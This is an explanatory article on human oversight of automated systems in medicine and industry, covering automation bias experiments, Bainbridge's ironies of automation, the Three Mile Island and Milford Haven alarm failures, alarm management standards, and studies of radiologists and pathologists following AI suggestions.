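# Human judgement in systems that turn sensor data into action in medicine and engineering

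## The stages from sensor reading to action, and where a person can step in

Many hospitals, aircraft, factories and bridges have systems that read sensors, interpret the readings and then recommend an action or carry it out. A person, such as a nurse, pilot, plant operator or inspector, usually remains nearby. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have studied that person's position for more than forty years because people tend to check a mostly reliable machine less, and the moments when checking matters most are rare. What a person can contribute depends largely on where they step in between the reading and the action, and on what they know at that moment that is missing from the system's inputs.

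The data-to-action chain runs from raw sensor data to information (the interpreted data), then to knowledge (what the information implies for the case at hand), and then to action.

### From a light signal to a ventilator setting

Suppose a patient is on a ventilator, a machine that pushes oxygen-enriched air into the lungs. A clip on the patient's finger shines red and infrared light through the skin, and a detector measures how much of each gets through as the blood pulses. These measurements are the data. The monitor converts them into an estimate of oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen, using the manufacturer's calibration curve, which is based on measurements from volunteers. If the estimate is 86% and the alarm limit is 90%, an alert sounds. The monitor has now turned the data into information that the patient's oxygen is low.

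The next step is to work out why the reading is low. The breathing tube may have slipped, mucus may be blocking it, the lungs may be getting worse, or the clip may be hanging half off a cold finger. Identifying the cause produces knowledge, in the sense above, and determines the action, such as clearing the tube, refitting the clip or turning up the oxygen. A more automated version of the equipment could raise the oxygen setting directly, without involving the nurse.

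Each conversion loses information or relies on an assumption. The clip measures light at one fingertip, so the system has no record of the patient's carbon dioxide unless another sensor measures it. The calibration holds only if the patient resembles the volunteers and keeps the finger reasonably warm and still. Averaging over several seconds smooths out the flicker from movement but delays detection of a real fall in saturation. The alarm limit turns a continuous quantity into a yes or a no, and a single limit for the whole ward would be wrong for some patients with chronic lung disease, whom doctors deliberately keep at a lower saturation. A rule that raises the oxygen whenever the saturation drops works only if the problem is too little oxygen and not, for example, a slipped tube.

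The nurse may know things that the sensors do not detect, such as that a colleague turned the patient a minute ago or that only one side of the chest is rising. Contextual judgement is a practitioner's assessment that uses facts about the particular case which the system's inputs do not contain. This is narrower than "expertise" or "intuition". A nurse who simply has a feeling about the same 86% is exercising contextual judgement only if something about this patient prompted the feeling. What counts as contextual judgement also changes with the system's inputs, because a carbon dioxide sensor or a camera could supply some of the facts that only the nurse could see before.

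### Four stages, each automated to its own degree

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides such a chain into four stages: acquiring data, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has no single level of automation. In the ordinary hospital version of the example, the equipment acquires and analyses the data automatically, while the nurse decides and acts. A ventilator that delivers exactly the oxygen concentration a doctor has typed in is fully manual at the decision stage and fully automatic at the action stage. Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, because they held that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace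 them.

Laid over the oxygen example, the stages give seven places where a person can step in.

| Point of intervention | Stage | In the oxygen example | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and checking sensors | Acquiring data | A manager buys carbon dioxide sensors; a nurse refits a loose clip | A bad signal can look normal on the display |
| Setting thresholds | Analysing | A doctor lowers this patient's alarm limit to 88% | The doctor must guess in advance what will matter |
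| Interpreting | Analysing | A nurse works out whether 86% reflects the lungs or the clip | She needs the raw signal, the patient and some time |
| Approving | Selecting a decision | The ventilator displays a proposed setting and waits | She may confirm without checking |
| Vetoing | Selecting and carrying out | The new setting takes effect in 30 seconds unless she stops it | She has to be there and notice |
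| Taking over | Carrying out | She disconnects the ventilator and squeezes air in by hand | She needs practice and an up-to-date picture of the patient |
| Reviewing afterwards | All four | The team goes through the night's alerts and changes the limits | It comes too late for last night's patient |

The choices of sensor and threshold affect every later case. The people who make them usually have time to think, but they may never meet the patient. These choices get less attention than decisions at the bedside (the middle rows), where people tend to picture human control happening.

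Two terms apply to more than one row of the table. An override occurs when a person rejects or reverses a machine's recommendation or action, for example by vetoing it or by switching the ventilator back to its old setting. Deferral is a rule by which the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it, for example when the light signal is too weak to give a reliable number.

A system can wait for a person to approve a change, or it can make the change unless the person vetoes it. A nurse may see the same screen and have the same formal authority in both designs, but the outcomes differ when she doesn't respond, which is common on a busy ward. If a ventilator proposes changing a patient's oxygen while she is busy with another patient, the oxygen stays as it was if the ventilator needs her approval, but changes if she can only interrupt it.

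Requiring approval is not always safer, because a patient can come to harm while a machine waits for someone to press a button. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that whether a person can step in depends on how quickly a failure unfolds. If several minutes are available, a person can work out what is happening and shut the process down by hand. If the failure unfolds within a few seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would do, and that engineers should not build the process if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

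### What people do when the aid is wrong

An approval step protects the patient only if the person approving would notice a bad proposal. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement, and it leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a nurse follows a ventilator's prompt to turn up the oxygen although the tube has visibly come loose. An omission error is failing to notice or act because the machine gave no prompt, as when a nurse overlooks a patient in distress because no alarm has sounded.

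A closely related problem is complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. This can go on for years without an error if the system happens not to fail. Designers hope instead for appropriate reliance, which means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

In the classic experiment on these errors, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people with and without a computerised aid on a simulated flight task (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in full what appears to be the same experiment. The description matches, including the 80 student volunteers in two groups that Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports in its account of the 1999 paper.

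The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. When a gauge went into its red zone, or their aircraft passed a marked point on the map, they had to press the correct button. There were 100 such events, spread over eight trials of just over eight minutes each. Half the students also had an aid that announced events and the button to press for each. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they could check the aid just by looking at another part of the same screen.

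The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while the unaided students missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the aided students followed 3.92 of them on average. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six, and one followed none.

Yet the aid helped overall. Aided students responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the others. The advantage came entirely from the 88 events on which the aid was right, where they scored 83.03 against 71.85. By subtraction, on the 12 events where the aid was wrong, the aided students got fewer than six right and the unaided students got almost all of them. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, unaided participants out-performed aided ones. In the NASA figures, that is true of the events on which the aid was wrong but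 not of the total. Which of the two results matters more depends on how serious a missed event is. This experiment counted every event equally, but on a ward some events would matter more than others.

The aided students knew the aid could fail, so ignorance of its limits does not explain their errors. They thought it was about 81% reliable at announcing events, when the true figure was 94%, and they underrated its instructions by a similar margin. A better clue is that students who felt the aid had taken over the monitoring made more errors of both kinds (the correlation was 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions). These were 39 undergraduates earning course credit, who had practised for ten minutes and faced no risk of a real crash, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about nurses or pilots, though researchers have since tested trained radiologists for the same bias. Most of the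 students followed wrong instructions even though they had heard a plain warning and evidently believed it. In Skitka's follow-up experiment, two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone.

### Bainbridge's argument about the person who only watches

Many automated systems leave people with little to do except watch, and then require them to act in an emergency. The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who only monitor automation, which becomes apparent when they have to take over. In a five-page paper on process plants and flight decks, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that monitoring has this effect. Her argument draws on other people's findings rather than an experiment of her own, and most later work on the subject starts from it.

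"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) describes designers who regard the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the role, yet leave the operator whatever tasks are too hard to automate. These tasks are monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails, and both are harder than the work that was automated.

Taking over from an automatic system requires manual skill and knowledge of what the process is doing. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Manual skill fades without use, so after a long spell of watching, an experienced operator may now control the process like an inexperienced one. When the process swings about, he cannot tell whether the plant is faulty or his own control is clumsy. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter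 to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act as soon as an alarm sounds has no time to do this, so he will be short of information. He also needs more skill than usual, because he takes over when something has gone wrong.

Monitoring is also difficult. Experiments on vigilance had shown that people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so an automatic alarm has to do the basic watching. Someone must then notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, Bainbridge observed, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She called the monitor's task impossible for a deeper reason. If engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person cannot check its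 decisions in real time. The person can at best judge whether they look acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate for the task to begin with, it is unclear how far to trust it here.

She also points out that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control. In the oxygen example, a ventilator that kept adding oxygen as a patient's lungs got worse would hold the saturation at 95% for hours. The nurse would need to watch how much oxygen the ventilator was delivering, but would have no reason to check while the saturation looked normal.

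Bainbridge suggested remedies, among them a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. She admitted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the most investment in training the people who stand by. She also reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of operators who had learned on manual ones, and that later generations could not be expected to have them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates this part of the argument: unskilled supervisors would not know what to look for.

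### Does more automation make failures worse?

Bainbridge's argument implies that the more of the chain a machine performs, the better the results should be when it works and the worse they should be when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues revisit their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which tested the idea. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree means the machine does more within a stage or takes on later stages.

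The analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1, because few of the original studies reported effect sizes. The degree of automation correlated at +0.51 with routine performance and at −0.34 with performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand. Workload and people's awareness of what the system was doing both tended to fall as automation rose, but these trends were weaker and results conflicted across studies.

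The greatest harm to performance after a breakdown appeared at the boundary between machines that analyse a situation and machines that also select the action. In the six experiments that spanned this boundary, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The proposed explanation is that choosing an action forces a person to keep track of what is going on. A nurse who reads off a recommended setting loses the practice she would get from deciding for herself how to respond to an alert. The explanation is plausible, but the −0.90 is less reliable than it looks because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown.

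Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected more broadly that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. In those four, more automation improved routine performance once (with airline pilots), worsened it once and made no difference twice. Only one of them, with air traffic controllers, measured how people performed when they returned to manual work, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted that ranking systems by level of automation helps designers much. Several airlines had based policies on a fixed scale of levels and then dropped them, because pilots switch automatic functions on and off in combinations that don't fit any such scale.

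Jamieson and Skraaning then ran their own test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They put expert operators in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator with varying amounts of automated help in following procedures, and found no support for the trade-off. Wickens and his co-authors replied that the experiment had tested something else, because a valve in the plant failed while the automated aid kept working, so the operators never had to cope without it. The experiment had few crews and no measure of routine performance, and the operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

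The reply is right about the valve. But the result is still useful, because when something goes wrong in a plant or a ward, the fault is usually in the plant or the patient rather than the aid, and these operators handled plant faults no worse with more help. Wickens and his colleagues themselves call the question open for professionals whose aid does fail. Balfe et al. tested experts in a complex simulation and say in *Impact of Automation* that some of the laboratory results held up there. Johnson (2025) still presents the trade-off as a clear finding of earlier research, which is fair only for students on laboratory tasks.

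### Why a good detector still gives mostly false alerts

The problems described so far come from people relying on machines too much. Arithmetic explains why alerts often lead people to rely on them too little.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. Prevalence is how common the true cases are. None of these tells a nurse what she wants to know when an alert sounds, which is how likely it is to be real. That figure is the positive predictive value, the share of a system's alerts that are correct:

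positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity checks 10,000 patients for a dangerous condition that 1% of them have, it will flag 90 of the 100 patients with the condition. It will also wrongly flag 990 of the 9,900 patients without it. Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts, or about 8%, will be real, even though the monitor classifies 90% of the patients in each group correctly.

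Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of correct alerts only to 9%. Raising specificity to 99% would bring it to 48%, because nearly all the false alerts come from the large number of patients who are fine. A higher alert threshold usually increases specificity but misses more true cases, so whoever sets it has to weigh false alerts against missed patients.

The same monitor is almost always right when it stays silent. It gives no alert for 8,920 patients and is wrong about ten of them. A nurse who works with it for a month will learn that alerts are seldom real and that patients without an alert are almost always safe. Both lessons are accurate, but acting on them will sometimes harm a patient, because she will dismiss one of the 90 real alerts or pass by one of the ten patients for whom no alert sounded.

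Contextual judgement can help a good deal here, as the formula shows. The 1% is the average patient's risk. Suppose the nurse knows that an hour ago this patient had a large dose of an opioid painkiller, which can slow breathing, and that the system has no record of it. If that puts the patient's risk at 10%, the same alert has an even chance of being real. For a patient whose risk is only 0.1%, it would be real less than 1% of the time. The benefit depends on how good her estimate is. If she mistakes the high-risk patient for the low-risk one, she will silence an alert that has an even chance of being real.

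## Alarms and advice in industrial control rooms

A nurse who doubts an alert can look at the patient, but an operator in the control room of a power station or refinery sees almost none of the plant directly, because the liquids and gases run inside closed pipes and vessels that may be hundreds of metres away. If a display shows that a valve is shut, the operator can usually check it only against other displays. Official investigations of the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Milford Haven in 1994 found that, in both cases, a display misled the operators about the position of a valve and alarms arrived faster than anyone could deal with them.

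### The lamp at Three Mile Island

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown in Pennsylvania, used water under high pressure to cool its core. A connected tank, the pressuriser, regulated the pressure, and a relief valve at the top opened if the pressure rose too far. Early on 28 March 1979 the pressure rose and the valve opened, as it should. It failed to close when the pressure fell, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

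The control room had a lamp for this valve. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the lamp showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Testing the lamp would not have exposed the mistake, because the control system had sent the signal.

Other instruments pointed to a leak. BTW Media lists a drain pipe that was hotter than normal, rising radiation in the reactor building, a filling sump and falling pressure in the cooling system. No instrument combined these signs into a reading of how much water remained around the core, so the operators judged it from the water level in the pressuriser. That level is normally a fair guide, but this time it rose while the reactor was losing water. The leak was at the top of the pressuriser, so water moved towards the opening,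 and steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed more water in.

Emergency pumps had started automatically and were injecting 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had learned to hold the pressuriser at a set level and feared that the system was filling completely, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the core was then uncovered for long periods and severely damaged. The Commission concluded that if the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

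The same crew therefore trusted a misleading machine output and overrode a correct automatic action. Both errors were consistent with the same false belief that the system was closed and nearly full. Telling the operators to trust the equipment either more or less would have corrected only one of these errors.

More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to silence the minor ones and pick out the important ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off scale. The alarm panel was a poor guide even on ordinary days. A shift supervisor told the Commission that he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit.

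Other investigations blamed operator error. The Commission agreed that the operators had turned a minor incident into a major accident, but thought this left the causes unexplained. Their training had not prepared them for a serious accident, and the emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve omitted the fact that water would keep escaping until someone closed a second valve, the block valve.

The best evidence for the Commission's view is an earlier incident at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. In September 1977 a relief valve there stuck open. The level in the pressuriser rose as the pressure fell, and the operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps. They were luckier, because the reactor was running at only 9% power and someone closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. A senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote a memorandum urging the company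 to send operators clear instructions, but it had led to no new instructions by the time of the accident at Three Mile Island 13 months later. Because two crews misread the same pattern in the same way, the display and the training are more likely causes than the individuals.

### Twenty-five alarms a minute at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and lightning started a fire there. During the morning, staff shut down every unit in the cracking plant, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, except the catalytic cracking unit. About five hours after the trouble began, roughly 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

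Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated the accident. Its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, describes how flammable liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve had failed shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, where the refinery burned off waste gas. The flare system could not handle so much liquid, and an outlet pipe failed.

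HSE's information sheet *Better Alarm Handling* (2000) reports that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can read an alarm, work out its cause and respond in that time. The operators could only acknowledge the alarms, which silences the sound without addressing the fault.

Fewer alarms might not have been enough, because HSE also found that the control screens gave no proper overview of the process. An overview that showed the flow into the vessel next to the flow out would have made it clear that the vessel was filling, whatever the control system indicated about the valve. HSE's list of failures includes poor maintenance and a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, so the alarm system was one of several causes.

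### Limits on alarms

Engineers responded to such accidents with alarm rationalisation, in which a team reviews a plant's alarms, decides which to keep, records the reason for each and sets priorities. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* gives the basic tests: an alarm should be useful to the operator, have a defined response, and sound early enough for the operator to carry out that response before things get worse. A signal that calls for no action fails these tests, even if an engineer might want it recorded.

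Most of the numerical limits come from EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, an industry body, and ISA-18.2, an American standard with an international counterpart, IEC 62682. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) compiles limits from the 2013 edition of the guide and the 2016 edition of the standard. These limits apply to large process plants with a central control room. EEMUA has since issued a fourth edition of its guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024).

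| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes, plant steady | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Stale alarms (active for a long time, such as 24 hours) | Under 5 (ISA) or under 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Alarms by priority | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | No set figure |

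The target of one alarm every ten minutes comes from an estimate of how long an operator needs to assess a problem, act and see the plant respond. An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Milford Haven's final alarm rate was about 25 times the threshold for a flood. These figures are based on an operator whose main job is to watch the plant, unlike a ward nurse or someone wearing an insulin pump.

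Average alarm rates can hide short bursts of alarms. If a console produced 275 alarms in 11 minutes and none for the rest of the week, it would average about 0.27 alarms per ten minutes, comfortably within the target, and would spend well under 1% of the week in a flood. Only the peak rate would reveal the problem. The IChemE Safety Centre points out that operators hardly need alarms while a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset.

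Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, surveyed 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals and found that only about a third met the EEMUA recommendation for the average alarm rate in normal operation. A simple first step is to fix the few alarms that repeat constantly, often because of a faulty sensor or a threshold set too close to the normal reading. But if most alarms have high priority, adjusting them one at a time can make things worse, and the team has to review the whole list.

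### What suppression hides

Rationalisation changes which alarms exist, while suppression stops an existing alarm from reaching the operator while its condition is active. The operator may suppress a nuisance alarm herself by "shelving" it, usually for a limited time, or an engineer may write a rule that suppresses alarms automatically.

When a pump stops, the flow falls, then the pressure, and each reading can trigger an alarm. The operator needs to know that the pump has stopped, and the other alarms add no information. An engineer can therefore add a rule that suppresses the low-pressure alarm whenever the pump is off.

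But if a pipe splits while the pump is off, the rule hides the alarm that might have led the operator to the split. The engineer has in effect diagnosed the low pressure in advance, by assuming that it always has the same cause when the pump is off. The operator may know that a contractor was working on that pipe an hour ago, but that knowledge doesn't help if she has no reason to check the pressure. She also can't tell from the lack of an alarm whether the pressure is normal or the system has suppressed the alarm.

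Shelving has a similar weakness at a change of shift, because the incoming operator may not know that her predecessor shelved an alarm. Operators at Three Mile Island testified to the Commission that a maintenance tag hanging on the panel covered an indicator light for a valve in the emergency water supply, much as shelving hides an alarm.

Suppression can remove an alarm from the system's displays and lists entirely or leave it where the operator can look it up. *Principles for alarm systems design*, a Norwegian guide, uses the term "filtering" for the most complete form, in which the operator cannot find the signal anywhere in the system. It also calls for a set of key alarms, including every important safety alarm, that remain visible and usable during an overload. A safer version of the pump rule would silence the low-pressure alarm but keep it on a list with the reason for its suppression,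 although the operator would still have to think of opening the list.

According to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), meeting the EEMUA recommendations may mean cutting alarms by a factor of ten, and companies struggle to do so while keeping operators aware of the state of the plant.

### Testing alarms and AI advice in a simulator

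Accident reports cannot show how the same operators would have done with better support. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested several kinds of support on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed the results of 87.

The participants worked in four groups. The first had an unfiltered alarm system and paper procedures. The second had rationalised alarms, and the third had these plus on-screen procedures. The fourth also had an AI system that detected a fault early, warned of its consequences and listed the recovery steps, shortened to fit the situation. Each group had one more kind of support than the group before it, so comparing neighbouring groups gives an estimate of each addition's effect.

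Everyone faced three faults. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed and the operator had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the operator had to switch to a backup that started slowly, while regulating a pump to hold the pressure. The hardest was a cooling fault that threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. Only a colleague in the plant could repair it, so the operator had to keep the reactor under control until the 18th minute.

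| Support added | Two simpler faults | Cooling fault with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalised alarms | Fewer alarms in the first fault; little other change | Fewer errors; operators kept control for longer |
| On-screen procedures | Faster response in the first fault | No clear improvement |
| AI advice | Faster reaction and recovery in both; better overall performance | More alarms acknowledged; no clear change in errors |

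AI advice produced the clearest gains, but only in the simpler faults. Reaction and recovery times were shorter with the advice (p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce differences this large in fewer than one in a thousand experiments). In the second fault, operators also set the pump more accurately, and the consequences for the plant were less severe. The error rate, which in these two faults meant failing to bring the pressure back under control, did not differ detectably between the groups with and without AI, so operators could apparently handle these faults without the advice.

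In the alarm flood, where help mattered most, rationalised alarms reduced errors and AI advice added no detectable improvement. The first finding, with a p-value of 0.034, is fragile because it came from one of 31 tests comparing the first two groups, and chance alone would make one or two of those tests look significant. The second finding is also weak, because with 21 people in each of the last two groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the advice.

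Operators with rationalised alarms had a longer "response time" in the cooling fault, which Amazu and colleagues define for this fault as how long the operator kept the reactor under control. A longer time is therefore better, although they treat it as a drawback.

The simulator's logs give only indirect evidence about workload. During the first fault, operators with AI advice opened fewer procedures and had fewer alarms to acknowledge or silence than those without it, which suggests less work. During the alarm flood, they acknowledged more alarms than the group without AI, so the advice did not reduce that task. Inferring workload from such logs is also unreliable. In an earlier control-room study cited by Amazu and colleagues, software classified workload from alarms, commands and speech with 61% accuracy for crews and about 72% for single operators.

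A larger limitation is that the paper describes no scenario in which the AI gave wrong advice, so the experiment cannot show whether operators would have caught a mistake, a task Skitka's students did badly. The experiment's participants were also mostly novices, and practised operators might gain less from advice on simple faults.

### When stepping in makes things worse

If automated support is reliable, an operator who intervenes, even one who is good at spotting the machine's mistakes, may add delay and error to a process that would otherwise have gone well.

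Suppose a protection system takes the right action 99% of the time. Over 10,000 occasions, it will make 100 mistakes. An operator who catches 70 of them but also overrides 1% of the correct actions will introduce 99 new mistakes. She increases the total by 29, even though she catches most of the system's mistakes. Her overrides reduce the overall harm only if the mistakes she catches would have done, on average, more than about 1.4 times as much harm as the ones she introduces.

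The usual answer is that the 99% is based on faults that have already happened or that designers have imagined, and that people are there to handle the others. Before Three Mile Island, American regulators had concentrated on the rupture of the largest cooling pipes. Bainbridge's argument would suggest that only equipment can respond fast enough to such a break. Regulators had paid much less attention to small leaks, which may need a person's response, although a 1974 study for the Atomic Energy Commission had found them much more likely than large breaks. A fault that is rare at any one plant may be fairly common across an industry, and the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island judged that an accident of this kind should have been expected after more than 400 reactor-years of operation in the United States.

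Three Mile Island supports both sides of the argument. The pumps responded correctly to a leak that the operators had not recognised, because the pumps did not depend on anyone's diagnosis. But they could only replace the lost water, and a person still had to close the block valve to stop the leak. Plants that rely on people to handle unforeseen faults also have to prepare them for such faults. Roger Mattson, a senior official of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, testified that regulators had seen the operator as "a force for good" and so thought it cautious to leave operators out of their safety calculations. Leaving them out is cautious only if operators never make things worse.

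Some interventions are much riskier than others. Closing the block valve would have done little harm if the relief valve had already been shut. Cutting back the pumps removed the core's protection because of a belief that conflicted with several instrument readings. A control room could let operators add protection freely but require independent evidence, such as a second measurement, before they remove any. At Milford Haven the protective step was to shut down the cracking unit, and HSE counts the attempts to keep it running among the failures. The two operators could have shut it down without reading all 275 alarms or finding the closed valve.

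## Reading medical images with AI suggestions

The operators at Milford Haven could check one display only against another. A radiologist reading a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, can check the software's suggestions against the image it analysed, and she has trained for years to read such images without help. She should therefore have as good a chance as anyone of catching a machine's mistakes. In some recent experiments radiologists usually missed them, but in the largest screening trials radiologists with AI found more cancers than radiologists without it.

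### What the software adds, and when the reader sees it

Developers train image-reading software on large collections of images with known diagnoses. For a new image, the software may mark a suspicious area, score the likelihood of disease, or assign a diagnostic category. A mark directs the reader's attention but leaves the interpretation to her. A category such as "probably cancer" covers more of the steps from data to action, because it interprets the image and largely determines the next step, a biopsy.

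Hospitals also choose when the reader sees this output. It may be on the screen before she starts, or she may call it up while she reads. She may also settle on her own answer first, then see the output and decide whether to change it. Software can also sort the images before anyone looks at them, using a score that determines how many people read each one. Sorting can save a lot of work in European breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram.

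A few systems work without a human reader. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, with no specialist checking the result. The software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

A radiologist who writes down "benign" before the software shows her "malignant" can compare the two answers. If she sees the software's answer first, she has to imagine what she would have thought without it. Reading the image before seeing the software's answer takes longer, though, and people may stick to an answer once they have given it.

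### Wrong suggestions on the screen

*Automation Bias in Mammography* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on the BI-RADS scale, where higher numbers generally mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The researchers simulated the AI, so they controlled when it was wrong. It was right on the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong on 12 of the remaining 40.

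| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced group read more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the least experienced, but still fewer than half. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that in practice can lead to a needless biopsy.

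An error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of the tools hospitals use, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes such tools cause. It may also understate how readily radiologists follow any single mistake, because a reader who sees an error in every third or fourth image has more chance to become suspicious than one who sees an error once a month. A more serious weakness is that nobody read the images without AI, which the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read than the others. That could explain part of the fall in accuracy, though it is unlikely to explain all 60 points of the fall among inexperienced radiologists.

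A newer experiment includes the missing comparison and uses a commercial product. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on work by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, published in July 2026. Ten readers interpreted mammograms without help and then, six weeks later, with software that marked suspicious areas and scored each out of 100. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 in which the software had failed to mark the cancer. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software.

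This was an omission error, whereas Dratsch's radiologists made commission errors by adopting a wrong category. False marks did much less damage. In 14 cases where the software had marked something harmless, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it, meaning they correctly cleared more healthy women. One normal mammogram had three marks, the highest scoring only 35. Six of the ten readers found something suspicious in it unaided, but only two did with the software. A low score may have reassured them about a spot that would otherwise have worried them.

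Eye tracking showed that readers fixated slightly less often on the cancers the software had missed (0.44 fixations a second, against 0.47 unaided), and that these fixations were slightly shorter. These changes are small compared with the 32-point fall in sensitivity, so the readers may well have looked at many of the tumours and dismissed them. This was a pilot study with few readers, and its cases contained far more software errors than a clinic would see.

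Pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope, often have to estimate a number rather than answer yes or no. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. This estimate matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. The experts first worked without AI, then repeated the task two weeks later with a real AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds each for half of the images. The AI was accurate on about half the images and made sizeable errors on the rest.

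With the AI's suggestions, the experts' mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown running. But Rosbach and colleagues also found that in 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert crossed the 25% mark, the minimum for one common genetic test, in the direction of the AI's advice. The AI corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 38. Estimates can therefore become more accurate on average while the decisions that depend on them get slightly worse.

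The paper's 7% figure for automation bias is the 38 harmful changes divided by all 560 estimates. In most of those estimates this error was impossible, because either the AI was right about the threshold or the expert was already wrong. The rate must be higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. However, some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI, since people who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, rarely give exactly the same number.

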